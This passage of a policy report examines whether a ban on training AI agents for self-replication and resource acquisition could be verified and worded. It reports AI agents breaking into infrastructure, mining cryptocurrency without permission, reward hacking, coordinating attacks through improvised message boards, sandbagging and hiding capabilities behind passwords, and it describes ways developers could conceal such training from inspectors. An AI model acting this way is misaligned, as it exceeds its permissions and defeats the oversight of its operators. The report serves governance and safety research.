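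METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, because that was outside the agreed scope. It had already called for investigations of that kind. Its questions included whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI deliberately trained some of the habits that made the attack possible. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it trained the research model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI's list of four patterns that contributed to the incident, including persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and "reward hacking", where a model earns its reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Customers want agents that keep trying and work well together, but those qualities also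 make a break-in more likely when the task is impossible and the barrier is weak. A ban on training for resource acquisition would still allow a company to train for persistence and collaboration.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The company found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs in ChatGPT's normal harness with its usual instructions. If the company's own measurement is right, a model's tendency to take resources depends heavily on the software and instructions around it as well as on its training.

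### How often agents do this unprompted

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models showed no sign of trying to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations. That finding still stands, since neither the ROME incident nor the Hugging Face attack is known to have involved an agent copying itself. The best evidence of unprompted replication still comes from the cases in which Pan and colleagues arranged for a system to discover that humans meant to shut it down.

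Finding nothing in a modest number of tests cannot rule out rare behaviour. If an agent tried to replicate in one run out of every 1,000, a tester who watched 500 runs would have about a 61% chance of seeing no attempts. Companies now run far more agents than that. The institute's result also predates the 2026 models, and a test in which every task is solvable may never put an agent under the pressure that seems to matter most.

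Counting runs individually can also mislead, because agents can influence each other. Only a small fraction of OpenAI's agents found the message board, but of the 533 that had already been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. A test of isolated agents would have missed how quickly the others joined. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

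The evidence therefore supports a stronger conclusion about resource acquisition than about replication. Capable agents sometimes take resources without permission when they have a hard or impossible task and a way to reach those resources. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens in ordinary use, where tasks are easier and safeguards are on. An agent could in principle copy itself for the same reason, but so far there is very little sign of agents doing that unless a person tells them to or sets up a situation that provokes it.

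### Training for something by accident

Neither Alibaba nor OpenAI wanted its agents to take resources, so in the ordinary sense neither company trained them for it. But "trained for" can also describe what the scoring rule rewarded. If agents earned more reward by breaking into a system, then training taught them to break in, even though nobody at the company intended it. In the ROME case, the claim that training rewarded coin mining is unproven and probably weak, since mining coins doesn't help repair a program. The claim is more plausible for OpenAI's training, because outside access could have supplied files that some tasks needed.

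What the developer knew also matters. The behaviour surprised Alibaba's team, which investigated and then trained against it. OpenAI had more warning. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

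Holding a developer responsible for every odd thing a model does in training would be harsh, and might discourage companies from publishing reports as frank as *Let It Flow*. But developers can check what they are rewarding. They can identify the attempts in which an agent exceeded its permissions, see whether those attempts scored better than the rest, and stop rewarding them. A developer that finds they did score better and keeps training without changing the scoring rule is knowingly teaching its agents to take resources. A ban that covered only training *intended* for that purpose would probably still allow this.

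## Whether an inspector could tell prohibited training from permitted training

To enforce a ban on replication training, an inspector would have to check what AI companies reward their agents for. Nobody can read directly what a model's weights mean, so she would have to rely on the records the company keeps and what its staff tell her.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
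| Total compute and chip logs | When the company trained a model, and on how many chips | What the model was learning |
| Datasets | Manuals, code and records of earlier agents at work | Whether the aim was replication or server administration, since the same material suits both |
| Training environments | Whether the agent could reach machines that nobody had granted it | Whether it earned reward for using them or for leaving them alone |
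| Scoring rules | Which outcomes the training strengthens | Why the company wanted those outcomes |
| Evaluation results | How well the model replicates, and whether the company was measuring this | How the model learned to do it |
| Staff records | Who asked for the work, and why | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Finished weights | What the model can do when somebody tests it | Which part of its training gave it the ability |

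The scoring rule is the most informative item, but companies are also very reluctant to show it to anybody.

### What the chips give away

During training, chips process a batch of examples, combine their results, update the weights and start again, so their power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that tracks this pattern in simulated power readings. When an operator claimed only to be running models and made no effort to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Varying the amount of work widely from cycle to cycle concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small trials, training a model equally well this way also took about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing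 power.

Power readings could help enforce a limit on large training runs, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. But a company that sells coding agents doesn't need to hide that it is training them, and power readings may not reveal what the agents are learning. The rhythm of the power draw depends on things like model size and batch size, which can be the same whether an agent is learning to copy itself or to repair software.

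Other chip data have the same limitation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only in cooperative settings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used a harder set of examples, with 59 of the 93 training jobs disguised. Both approaches sort jobs into broad types, such as training a model and running one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such sorting is too coarse for rules that prohibit specific types of AI development.

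Replication training may also use too little computing to notice. Fine-tuning the smallest model that replicated itself in Pan and colleagues' study on a billion tokens would take one H100 roughly a day. Reinforcement learning that needed 100 times as much computing would still occupy sixteen H100s for only about six days. That is less than 0.1% of the computing in a project that uses 2,000 H100s for two months. Baker and colleagues considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly because checking smaller ones would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing.

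### The same run with two scoring rules

Suppose a company does two training runs, a "deployment run" and a "copying run". Both start with the same open-weight model and use the same harness and simulated network. The agent has a password for only one machine on the network, and its instruction in both runs is to start a second model server. In the deployment run, it earns a point if a model server on that machine answers a test question. In the copying run, it earns a point only if a working copy of its own model answers from a machine that nobody gave it access to.

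The deployment run produces an agent that many customers would pay for, while the copying run produces one that has practised self-replication and resource acquisition. Yet an inspector would find the same chip logs, data and simulated network in both cases. The code might differ only in which machine the scoring program contacts and which model it checks for there.

The records of the agents' attempts would also differ, because every successful attempt in the copying run ends on a machine the agent had no permission to use. Companies have their own reasons to keep such records. Alibaba's team, for example, used its records to trace the suspicious traffic back to its agent. An inspector couldn't read all the records, but she could sample them. If 1% of the exercises in a larger run rewarded copying, a random sample of 200 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If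 only 0.1% did, the chance would be about 18%.

The training environment alone could badly mislead an inspector. A developer who wants to train an agent not to take other people's machines also needs a simulated network where the agent can reach such machines. Alibaba built tasks with hidden security traps for much the same purpose after the ROME incident. An environment for teaching restraint could be identical to one for teaching replication, except that its scoring rule penalizes the behavior instead of rewarding it.

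### Why scoring rules are hard to inspect

Some scoring rules cannot be read by an inspector as code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study based on Alibaba's Qwen models, describes four ways to score coding agents: tests run on the agent's program, judges that follow a written list of criteria, signals learned from how users behave, and evaluation by other agents. A judge that is a model may reward things that are not in its written criteria. The scoring also has to change as the agent improves, so the rule an inspector reads might not be the one in use a month later.

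Even simple scoring code can reward something its author didn't intend. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which realistic bugs in scoring programs gave high rewards to wrong answers in mathematics, tool use and coding. In the deployment run, a scoring program would also reward unauthorised copying if it checked whether *any* machine was answering instead of whether the granted machine was. The inspector could read an innocent description of the rule and miss this bug.

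An inspector might not get to read the scoring rule at all. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers who release a research agent typically publish the model and its training data, but not a version of the scoring rule that others can run. Companies have a strong commercial reason to withhold it. A model is soon out of date, but a good scoring rule can help train the next one, and a competitor who saw the rule could copy it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that outside evaluators can usually only question a model and read its answers, without access to its training data, algorithms or weights.

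An inspector might be able to test a scoring rule without reading it. She could prepare records of made-up attempts, some ending with a server on the granted machine and others with an unauthorised copy, and see how the company's program scores them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends that developers test their own scoring programs in a similar way before training. The inspector would have to keep these records secret, or the company could write a rule that detected them.

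Confidential computing could protect both sides' secrets. They first agree on the program that will run the test. A protected part of a chip then runs it on the encrypted material and releases only the result, signed so that both sides know where it came from. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data. He thinks existing versions are probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on them to keep state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China. That makes them poorly suited to inspecting a military contractor.

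### Splitting the copying run into harmless tasks

A developer who expected such a test could avoid writing any rule that would fail it. The copying run breaks down into four exercises that a company might well sell as products:

- a security exercise rewards the agent for showing that it can get into a practice machine;
- a transfer exercise rewards it for moving a very large file without damaging it;
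- a deployment exercise rewards it for starting a model server;
- an operations exercise rewards it for keeping a service running after a restart.

None of these rewards the agent for copying itself. An inspector would find them at many companies that train general-purpose agents, and could hardly object to the combination. After training, the developer or anyone who had downloaded the model could prompt it to carry out the whole sequence.

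If the developer splits the run into four exercises, the model gets no practice in combining the steps, which small models already struggle to do. The developer could make up some of the loss with long, legitimate tasks, such as updating the software on a hundred machines that all belong to the customer. The resulting model would probably still be somewhat worse at replicating itself than one trained openly to do so, and the ban would have had that effect even though the inspector found no violation.

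A developer could also divide the skills among several models. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, warn that someone might get around safeguards by combining smaller models into a large system, and say it is unclear how evaluations of the parts would detect this.

### Safety testers build the same environments

Some people who build replication environments are trying to prevent replication. The UK AI Security Institute's replication tasks and Pan and colleagues' trials have all the parts of a training environment. They count as tests only because no one uses the scores to update the model's weights.

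Chip logs could help by showing whether a testing institute's computers train models or only run them. If they only run them, the institute is probably not using its environments to produce a better replicator. But testers sometimes have good reason to train models too. Harack and colleagues list fine-tuning among the ways to find abilities that a model doesn't show at first. A tester who wants to know how dangerous an open-weight model could become in a criminal's hands may have to train it to replicate, as the criminal would. That training would use the same scoring rule as the copying run and differ only in its purpose.

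A company could take advantage of this by putting a self-replication run under its safety team. An inspector would have trouble disproving the stated purpose, but she could check whether the team had declared the experiment in advance, kept it on an isolated network and deleted the weights afterwards. She could treat an undeclared replication environment as suspicious no matter who built it. The paperwork should stay light, because if institutes gave up this testing for fear of an accusation, governments would know less about which models can replicate.

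### Most flagged runs would be innocent

Prohibited runs would presumably be rare, so even a fairly accurate test could flag more permitted runs than prohibited ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies carry out 1,000 training runs in a year and 5 of them are prohibited. A test that catches 90% of the prohibited runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag, on average, 4.5 prohibited runs and about 50 permitted ones.

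Eleven out of twelve investigations would therefore target a company that had done nothing wrong, and each might expose that company's scoring rules. A government could request inspections to learn a rival's methods. The test could wrongly flag only about 0.45% of permitted runs if half of its flags were to be right. That rate seems unachievable without access to the scoring rules, because security testing and safety research look so much like replication training.

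A second test with the same accuracy would cut the flags to about six or seven, four of them correct, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But a security company's exercises would probably set off both tests for the same reason. The assumption that a test catches 90% of prohibited runs is also generous, because the test would miss developers who had split their training into ordinary tasks.

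### How ready the technical methods are

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their proposal relies on a "proof of training", evidence that a model came from a particular set of data, code and settings.

A company would save its weights at intervals during training, along with a record of what happened in between. An inspector could pick a stretch at random, repeat it on a computer that both sides trusted, and check that the weights came out the same, apart from small differences that hardware can cause. If the company had secretly used a scoring rule other than the one it declared, the weights should have changed differently. A match would show that the declared rule was the real one, but somebody would still have to decide whether that rule was aimed at replication.

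The estimates of how soon such methods will be ready vary widely:

| Method | Readiness | Assessment by | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Ansari | Who rented chips, and how many |
| Recognising training from chip data | Usable now with a cooperative operator | Ansari | Whether training took place |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | Ansari | How much computing a run used |
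| Re-running parts of the training | Unsolved technical problems | Baker and colleagues | Whether the company trained as it declared |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement, effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues | Possibly what the training was for |

The methods that are ready now reveal the least about what a model is learning, except for those that rely on people. Even counting operations, which would reveal nothing about scoring rules, could take years to become practical. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use, a total of five and a half to eight years. He also considers proof of training among the least mature methods. Zhou and Freeman's forecast suggests that small replicators may arrive long before those chips are widespread.

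Giving inspectors more access could make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for it, although most of the methods they examined need years of research. But access to a company's large data centres would not help inspectors detect replication training done elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that states might be able to verify a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing power. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once a model's weights have spread widely.

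### Asking the people who did the work

An inspector can't learn from a chip why a company wanted a particular scoring rule, but an engineer who works there may know. Baker and colleagues suggest that a whistleblower programme could let employees see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. An engineer who noticed that a training environment was missing from the declaration could then report the omission. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

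Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The doubts seem better founded for replication training, because a handful of engineers could fine-tune a small model, whereas OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 99% if 100 people know, but only about 23% if five do.

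If the company splits the work, the engineers on each part may not know the project's overall purpose. Fewer people could also know as AI takes over more of the research. Still, a programme like this would be cheap, and a company planning a secret training run for self-replication would have to worry about every person it told.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips, and would let governments use challenge inspections to find undeclared ones. But inspectors would learn little from the hardware about the rules used to score a model in training. To enforce a replication ban, they would need to sit with the engineers who build training environments, attend their design reviews and ask why they had chosen a particular reward.

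Companies might accept this from their own government under strict confidentiality rules, but the United States and China would be much less likely to accept it from each other. An inspector will remember what she has seen, whereas a testing program can release a single result and delete the rest. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments interview or survey technical staff, which would reveal less but could begin without a treaty.

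### Testing the finished model

A government could test the model instead of inspecting its training records. The test would show whether the model can replicate itself, but usually not whether anybody trained it to. A score as high as GLM-5.2's could come from ordinary training.

An inspector might look for a model that replicates much better than its other skills would suggest. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between replication and general ability, so ability accounted for only about 48% of the variation between models (0.69 squared). Many models would therefore replicate noticeably better than expected without having been trained to do so. An unusually good result could justify asking for the scoring rules, but it would be weak evidence of a violation.

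A developer could also hide a model's ability to replicate. Harack and colleagues describe a model trained to show a prohibited skill only when it receives a password. Ordinary tests would miss the skill, and the researchers are unsure whether even skilled people with full access to the model, data and code would detect the trick without extensive testing. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. A model that fails a replication test may therefore still be able to replicate. Passing the test does show that a model can replicate under the test's conditions, and an inspector can establish this without knowing how the model learned to do it.

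## How a ban could be worded, and what each wording would catch

Developers must be able to tell in advance what a ban forbids, and inspectors must know what would prove a breach. The four one-sentence clauses below are illustrative, and no government has proposed any of them.

- Purpose clause: "No one may train an AI system in order to make it copy itself to other machines without explicit human approval."
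- Score clause: "No one may release or run an AI system that makes a working copy of itself in more than 10% of attempts on the official replication test."
- Reward clause: "No one may train an AI system with a scoring rule that rewards it for copying itself, or for obtaining resources, beyond what the exercise permits."
- Conduct clause: "No one may release or run an AI system that copies itself to another machine without explicit human approval."

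The reward clause needs the words "beyond what the exercise permits" because a developer who trains a replicator on a simulated network owns every machine in it, so all of the copies are authorised in the real world. The relevant permission is the one the agent has within the exercise.

| Case | Sensible result | Purpose clause | Score clause | Reward clause | Conduct clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
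| A company's agent starts copies of itself on cloud servers, within a monthly budget | Permit | Permits | Probably forbids | Permits | Permits if a budget counts as approval |
| A coding model mines cryptocurrency during training, though nobody asked it to | Make the developer correct the training | Permits | Misses the mining | Forbids only if mining earned reward | Permits, since the model made no copy |
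| An open-weight model replicates only in a harness that somebody else wrote | Put duties on both parties | Permits | Depends on the harness in the test | Permits | Forbids what the user does, but not the release |
| A safety tester trains models to replicate on an isolated network | Permit, with conditions | Unclear | Forbids if the training works | Forbids | Permits |
| A military agent copies itself from one enemy machine to the next | Forbid | Permits if an officer's approval counts | Forbids if it scores above 10% | Forbids if it practised this in training | Permits if an officer's approval counts |

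The "sensible result" column is a judgement, and a government that wants such military agents would dispute the last entry.

### Where the clauses go wrong

The score clause would probably stop companies from using good cloud agents. A replication test mostly measures whether an agent can get a server, install a model on it and check that the model responds. An agent that does this well for its owner will easily exceed 10%, even if it never goes over its budget.

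The mining case is modelled on Alibaba's ROME. The purpose clause doesn't apply because nobody wanted the coins, and a replication test would miss the mining because it counts only copies. The reward clause comes closest to applying, but a prosecutor would have to show that the scoring rule had rewarded the mining, and Alibaba has published nothing that would settle whether it did. Drafters could extend the conduct clause to cover resources as well as copies, but Alibaba would then have broken the law as soon as its agent started mining.

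Neither clause about training applies to the open-weight model and the harness, because the model's developer didn't train it for replication and whoever wrote the harness didn't train anything. The conduct clause covers the person who runs the two together, but by then copies may already be spreading.

The safety tester violates the reward clause because she uses the same scoring rule as a developer who wants a replicator. Her position under the purpose clause is unclear, because she trains the model to replicate but does so to learn how dangerous it could become. The score clause is worse still, because more thorough testing makes her more likely to end up running an illegal model.

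The purpose and conduct clauses would not catch the military agent, because a human officer approved its mission. The owners of the machines did not approve it, but neither clause requires their approval.

Better definitions would fix the budget and military cases, and an exemption would help the tester. The open-weight case is harder because the developer has done nothing that a rule about training would normally forbid.

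### Purpose tests in the weapons conventions

Germs and toxic chemicals also have many peaceful uses, so the treaties against biological and chemical weapons both define what they ban by its purpose. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (text reproduced by the National Academies).

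The arms-control expert Jozef Goldblat was sceptical of this wording, arguing in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997) that nobody can verify a hostile intention. Countries have never agreed how much of a germ each peaceful purpose requires, and they don't have to declare what they hold. The convention doesn't restrict research, perhaps because civilian and military research are hard to tell apart. A purpose clause for AI would have the same problem, because an AI needs much the same training to administer servers as to replicate itself.

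The convention also covers equipment "designed to use" such agents in war, and countries soon disagreed about what that meant. Switzerland reserved the right to decide which items were covered. The United States objected and proposed to count items whose design showed that they could have no other use, or that they were intended to be capable of the forbidden use. Goldblat thought few items would meet those criteria. A training environment that rewards replication would probably not meet the "no other use" test either, since safety testers use identical environments.

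The negotiators defined "protective" more clearly, agreeing that it covered things like masks, air filters and detectors, but not keeping germs for defence, retaliation or deterrence. A replication ban could likewise allow armies to build software that finds and removes replicators, but forbid them to keep their own replicators for retaliation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a physical check. It exempts toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Inspectors from the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the convention, can measure the chemicals at a site even though they can't know what a chemist intends.

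Counting practice attempts can help distinguish measuring a model from training it, whereas a file of weights has no meaningful quantity to count. A tester estimating a model's success rate to within about five percentage points needs roughly 400 attempts, none of which has to change the weights. A laboratory that rewarded a model over 100,000 attempts while claiming only to measure it would have to justify that claim. This check wouldn't clear a tester who trains models to find the worst case, so she would have to declare her work in advance.

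Under the chemical convention, a plant also doesn't count as a weapons factory if it makes a listed chemical only as an unavoidable by-product, the chemical is at most 3% of its output, and the plant is open to inspection. A similar rule would suit the mining case by letting a developer continue training even if its agents occasionally exceeded their permissions, as long as the developer recorded and reported the incidents and kept them rare. The limit would have to be far lower than 3%, though, because 3% of a million attempts is 30,000 incidents.

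The closest parallel to the open-weight case is the binary weapon, which keeps two chemicals apart until they mix to form the poison. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats the ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in amounts that suit it. A law could likewise cover someone who supplied weights or a harness to help build a replicator. It wouldn't cover the developer of a general-purpose model, just as the convention doesn't cover an honest maker of industrial chemicals.

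These treaties are evidence that states will sign a ban based on purpose. They are much weaker evidence that such a ban would work for software, because the chemical convention depends on goods that inspectors can count and weigh.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls on hacking tools are a closer precedent because they apply to software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agree on which sensitive goods need an export licence. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the group's controls on "intrusion software" to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance tools against dissidents. Britain and France persuaded the group to add the controls in 2013.

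The Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software by what it does. It is software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and it either extracts data or changes how a program runs so that the program follows outside instructions. Companies needed an export licence for the tools that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and for the technology for developing it, but not for the intrusion software itself. Slides in the group's *Changes made to the lists* explain that otherwise exporting any infected device could have been a violation.

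Critics noticed early on that this wording would also cover defenders. An article on Just Security warned that countries would struggle to write rules that covered the spyware FinFisher but not automatic updaters or information about security flaws. Privacy International had campaigned for tighter controls on surveillance exports, but it acknowledged in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that the new controls might catch some legitimate security products.

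In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed writing the controls into American law. Its notice, the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), stated that they would cover products for testing a network's defences and unpublished research on security flaws. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the department received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the rule covered far more than intended, burdened honest businesses and could cripple security research.

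The department withdrew the proposal and went back to the other members, who refused to narrow the wording in 2016 but agreed to changes in December 2017. The amended text, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), exempts technology shared to report security flaws or respond to attacks. It also exempts software designed only to provide updates, if the updates run with the permission of "the owner or administrator of the system receiving" them and don't install intrusion software or the tools that control it. The American rule took effect in January 2022, eight years after the original agreement.

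The drafters defined a hacking tool largely by its technique, which was a mistake because defenders use the same techniques as attackers. The reward clause has the same flaw, since it would catch the safety tester. The fix for the hacking-tool definition would also help a replication ban. An exemption for named defensive activities would protect the tester, and a rule based on whether the receiving machine's owner gave permission would distinguish the cloud agent from the military one.

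The American rule has another exemption that a replication ban shouldn't copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that the export rules don't apply to published software. A similar exemption would exempt every open-weight model from the ban.

The comparison is limited because Wassenaar requires licences rather than banning anything. A company wrongly covered by the controls could still apply for permission, but under a ban it would have to stop, so a badly drafted ban would do more harm. The episode also doesn't show that the controls reduced abuse. Hinck notes that the European Union had intrusion software on its control list from 2015, yet reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued.

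### "Self"

If "self" means the same weights, the ban would not cover experiments in which an AI installed a different model. GLM-5.2 installed Llama on the devices it reached, and the Claude and GPT agents in the Palisade tests installed a Qwen model. The Beijing scientists' wording, which covers new systems as capable as the original, would still not cover what Claude Opus 4.6 did, because the Qwen model it installed was much weaker.

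A ban that uses the word "replication" could also miss an agent that moves between machines. The agent could install itself on a second machine, delete itself from the first and repeat this indefinitely. Its owner could argue that it had never replicated, because it had never kept more than one copy.

A definition based on function would cover all of these. It could define a copy as any AI system that the original starts on another machine and that can continue the original's task after the original stops. This would include an agent that copies only its text files and keeps using a company's model. It would also include much ordinary work, such as an agent that installs a customer-service model on a new server and leaves it running. The ban would then rely almost entirely on the word "approval" to keep such work legal.

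### "Explicit human approval"

The strictest reading requires a person to approve every copy. This is reasonable for a system that might be dangerous, but impractical for the cloud agent. If the agent started 200 copies on a busy day, approving them at a minute each would take someone more than three hours, and by the end that person would probably be approving them without looking.

An approval should state how many copies may exist, where, and until when. Approving a budget instead would limit copies poorly, because the number of copies a given sum can run depends on the kind of agent. If the cheapest server costs $5 a month, $500 pays for a month of running 100 agents that consist of text files and use somebody else's model. The same $500 would run a single copy of the 122-billion-parameter model in the Palisade tests for about three or four days.

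The limit also has to apply to the total number of copies, including those made by other copies. If an owner approves ten copies and each inherits permission to make ten more, the third generation alone could have 1,000.

The loosest version is standing approval, in which an owner tells an agent to copy itself whenever that seems useful. A human has explicitly approved the copying, but the approval gives them very little control over it. A law could accept standing approval only while the owner can still list and delete the copies. Copies in a company's cloud account would usually meet that condition, but those on an enemy's air-gapped network would not.

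The law must also specify whose approval counts. The operator should approve the copying, and the owner of the receiving machine should agree to host the copy, as in the Wassenaar exemption for updates. In the cloud, the customer could give both approvals within the provider's terms. Approval an agent gets by deception should not count. Participants in The Future Society's London session expected that capable models might persuade people to give them access or obtain resources for them.

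### "Resources"

Almost everything an agent does uses resources, so a ban can't cover every gain in resources. A coding agent that downloads a free software library, for example, has obtained something it didn't have before. The London participants tried to draw the line by size, but did not define what counts as a "large" financial or cloud service.

Setting a minimum size works fairly well for money and computing power. A law could exempt a few cents or a few minutes of processor time and still cover an agent that diverts a rack of GPUs. A minimum doesn't work for credentials, because a single password may give access to a company's whole network. Any use of a credential that nobody gave the agent should probably count, however little the agent does with it.

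An agent may also have permission to use a machine for some purposes but not others. ROME was already running on Alibaba's servers when it diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining, so a rule against breaking into new machines would not have covered this. The test should be whether the agent's operator and any other owner of the resource had allowed that use.

Honest earnings are harder to classify. An agent might do freelance work and rent a server with the money it earns. The customer paid willingly and the cloud company got its rent, so nobody has lost anything, but the agent now has computing power that its operator never granted. If the concern is losing control of the system, the law should cover this case unless the operator approves the server.

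### "Intended"

Liability can depend on what a developer wanted, what it knew, what it should have known, or only what happened. Under the purpose clause as drafted, it depends on what the developer wanted, which is the hardest of these to prove.

The American hacking-tool rule uses a lower standard. Its main licence exemption doesn't apply if the exporter "knows or has reason to know" that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A prosecutor can prove this with emails, warnings and logs, and doesn't have to prove that the exporter wanted the tool used that way.

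Adding the same words to the reward clause would give a sensible result in the mining case. Alibaba had no reason to expect mining before the firewall alerts, but once its team had traced the traffic to the agent, it would have had to check whether the scoring rule favoured those attempts and, if so, correct it. OpenAI's duty would have begun when one of its teams found forbidden internet access, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

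This standard is weak because a developer that never looks at its logs has less reason to know what happened in training. To address this, the law could require every developer above a certain size to search its training records for actions outside the agent's permissions. A small team fine-tuning an open-weight model would be exempt, but could still train a self-replicating model.

The safety tester, who knows perfectly well what her scoring rule rewards, would still need an exemption.

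### Scores and the tests behind them

The score clause avoids most of these definitions because nobody has to decide what a developer intended, but it needs a reliable test. If a model fails 29 independent attempts in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 10%, assuming the model performed as well as it could.

A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test. It might do this because its developer trained it to, or because it detects that it is being tested. Participants in the London session said that advanced systems have already behaved differently when they detected that they were being observed.

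Supporters of thresholds answer that testers should try as hard as they can to draw out what a model can do, giving it good tools and many attempts, and fine-tuning it on the task if necessary. This makes sandbagging harder, but a tester who fine-tunes the model this way is training it to replicate, so she would need the exemption from the reward clause. With enough fine-tuning, many ordinary models might also reach the threshold, and the test would then measure how easily somebody could turn a model into a replicator. That is more useful to know about an open-weight model than about a closed one.

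Scores also depend on the harness. In the best case, inherited notes alone nearly doubled the success rate of Zhou and Freeman's small model. A developer could therefore get a model approved in a plain harness, and a user could make a similar improvement soon afterwards.

Regulators can allow for this with a safety margin. If better software might double a model's success rate, a regulator who wants to keep the real rate below 10% should set the limit at 5%. Showing that a model is below 5% with the same confidence takes 59 failures in a row instead of 29, which is feasible. The bigger drawback is that a lower limit forbids more harmless cloud agents. A factor of two may also be too small, since it comes from one model doing one job.

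Even a good test goes out of date, because developers may train on its tasks once they are public and attackers write better harnesses. The usual remedy is scheduled revision. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, has reviewed its lists every year since 1996. Its *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* (2017) records that one limit for fast computers rose from 16 to 29 "weighted teraflops", a measure of computing speed. By December 2022 the limit was 70.

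The group presumably raised the limit because ordinary computers had become faster and controlling them no longer made sense. If regulators raised a replication limit because ordinary models had become better at replicating, they would legalise the systems they had meant to prevent. They would instead have to keep the limit where it was and strengthen the test harness every year, which would probably put more commercial agents over the limit each time.

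## Whether cloud and compute providers could enforce the ban

Every copy of an AI system has to run on somebody's machine, so instead of regulating training, a government could require the companies that supply computers and internet connections to find unapproved copies and switch them off. This would enforce something like the conduct clause, which forbids running a system that copies itself without human approval. A provider would only have to work out whether its customer had agreed to whatever was running, not what a developer had intended or what a scoring rule had rewarded.

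Most of the work would fall to compute providers, from Amazon and Alibaba to small firms that rent out a few hundred graphics processors. Internet providers and companies that sell access to closed models would also need duties, since some copies of a self-replicating model would never use a rented server. All of them would act only after a copy existed, so they would have to remove copies faster than new ones appeared.

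### How fast they would have to be

Suppose each copy makes *a* attempts a day to start another, each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the copy survives for *T* days. The average number of new copies it leaves is

*R* = *s* × *a* × *T*

and the population shrinks when *R* is below 1. If 5% of attempts succeed and each copy makes two a day, a copy that survives for ten days leaves one successor, so the population holds steady. If providers remove copies after three days, *R* falls to 0.3.

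Getting *R* just below 1 isn't enough. At an *R* of 0.9, 1,000 copies would make about 9,000 more before the population died out. At 0.3, they would make about 430 more.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts a day | Average survival at which *R* reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 10 days |
| 5% | 24 | 20 hours |
| 19% | 24 | About 5 hours |
| 33% | 24 | About 3 hours |

The last three rows assume one attempt an hour because Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. The 19% and 33% are the success rates of two Qwen models they tested against one weak server. These rows are too pessimistic for now, because an agent outside a laboratory would first have to find a badly protected machine with a suitable processor, which could take far longer than an hour.

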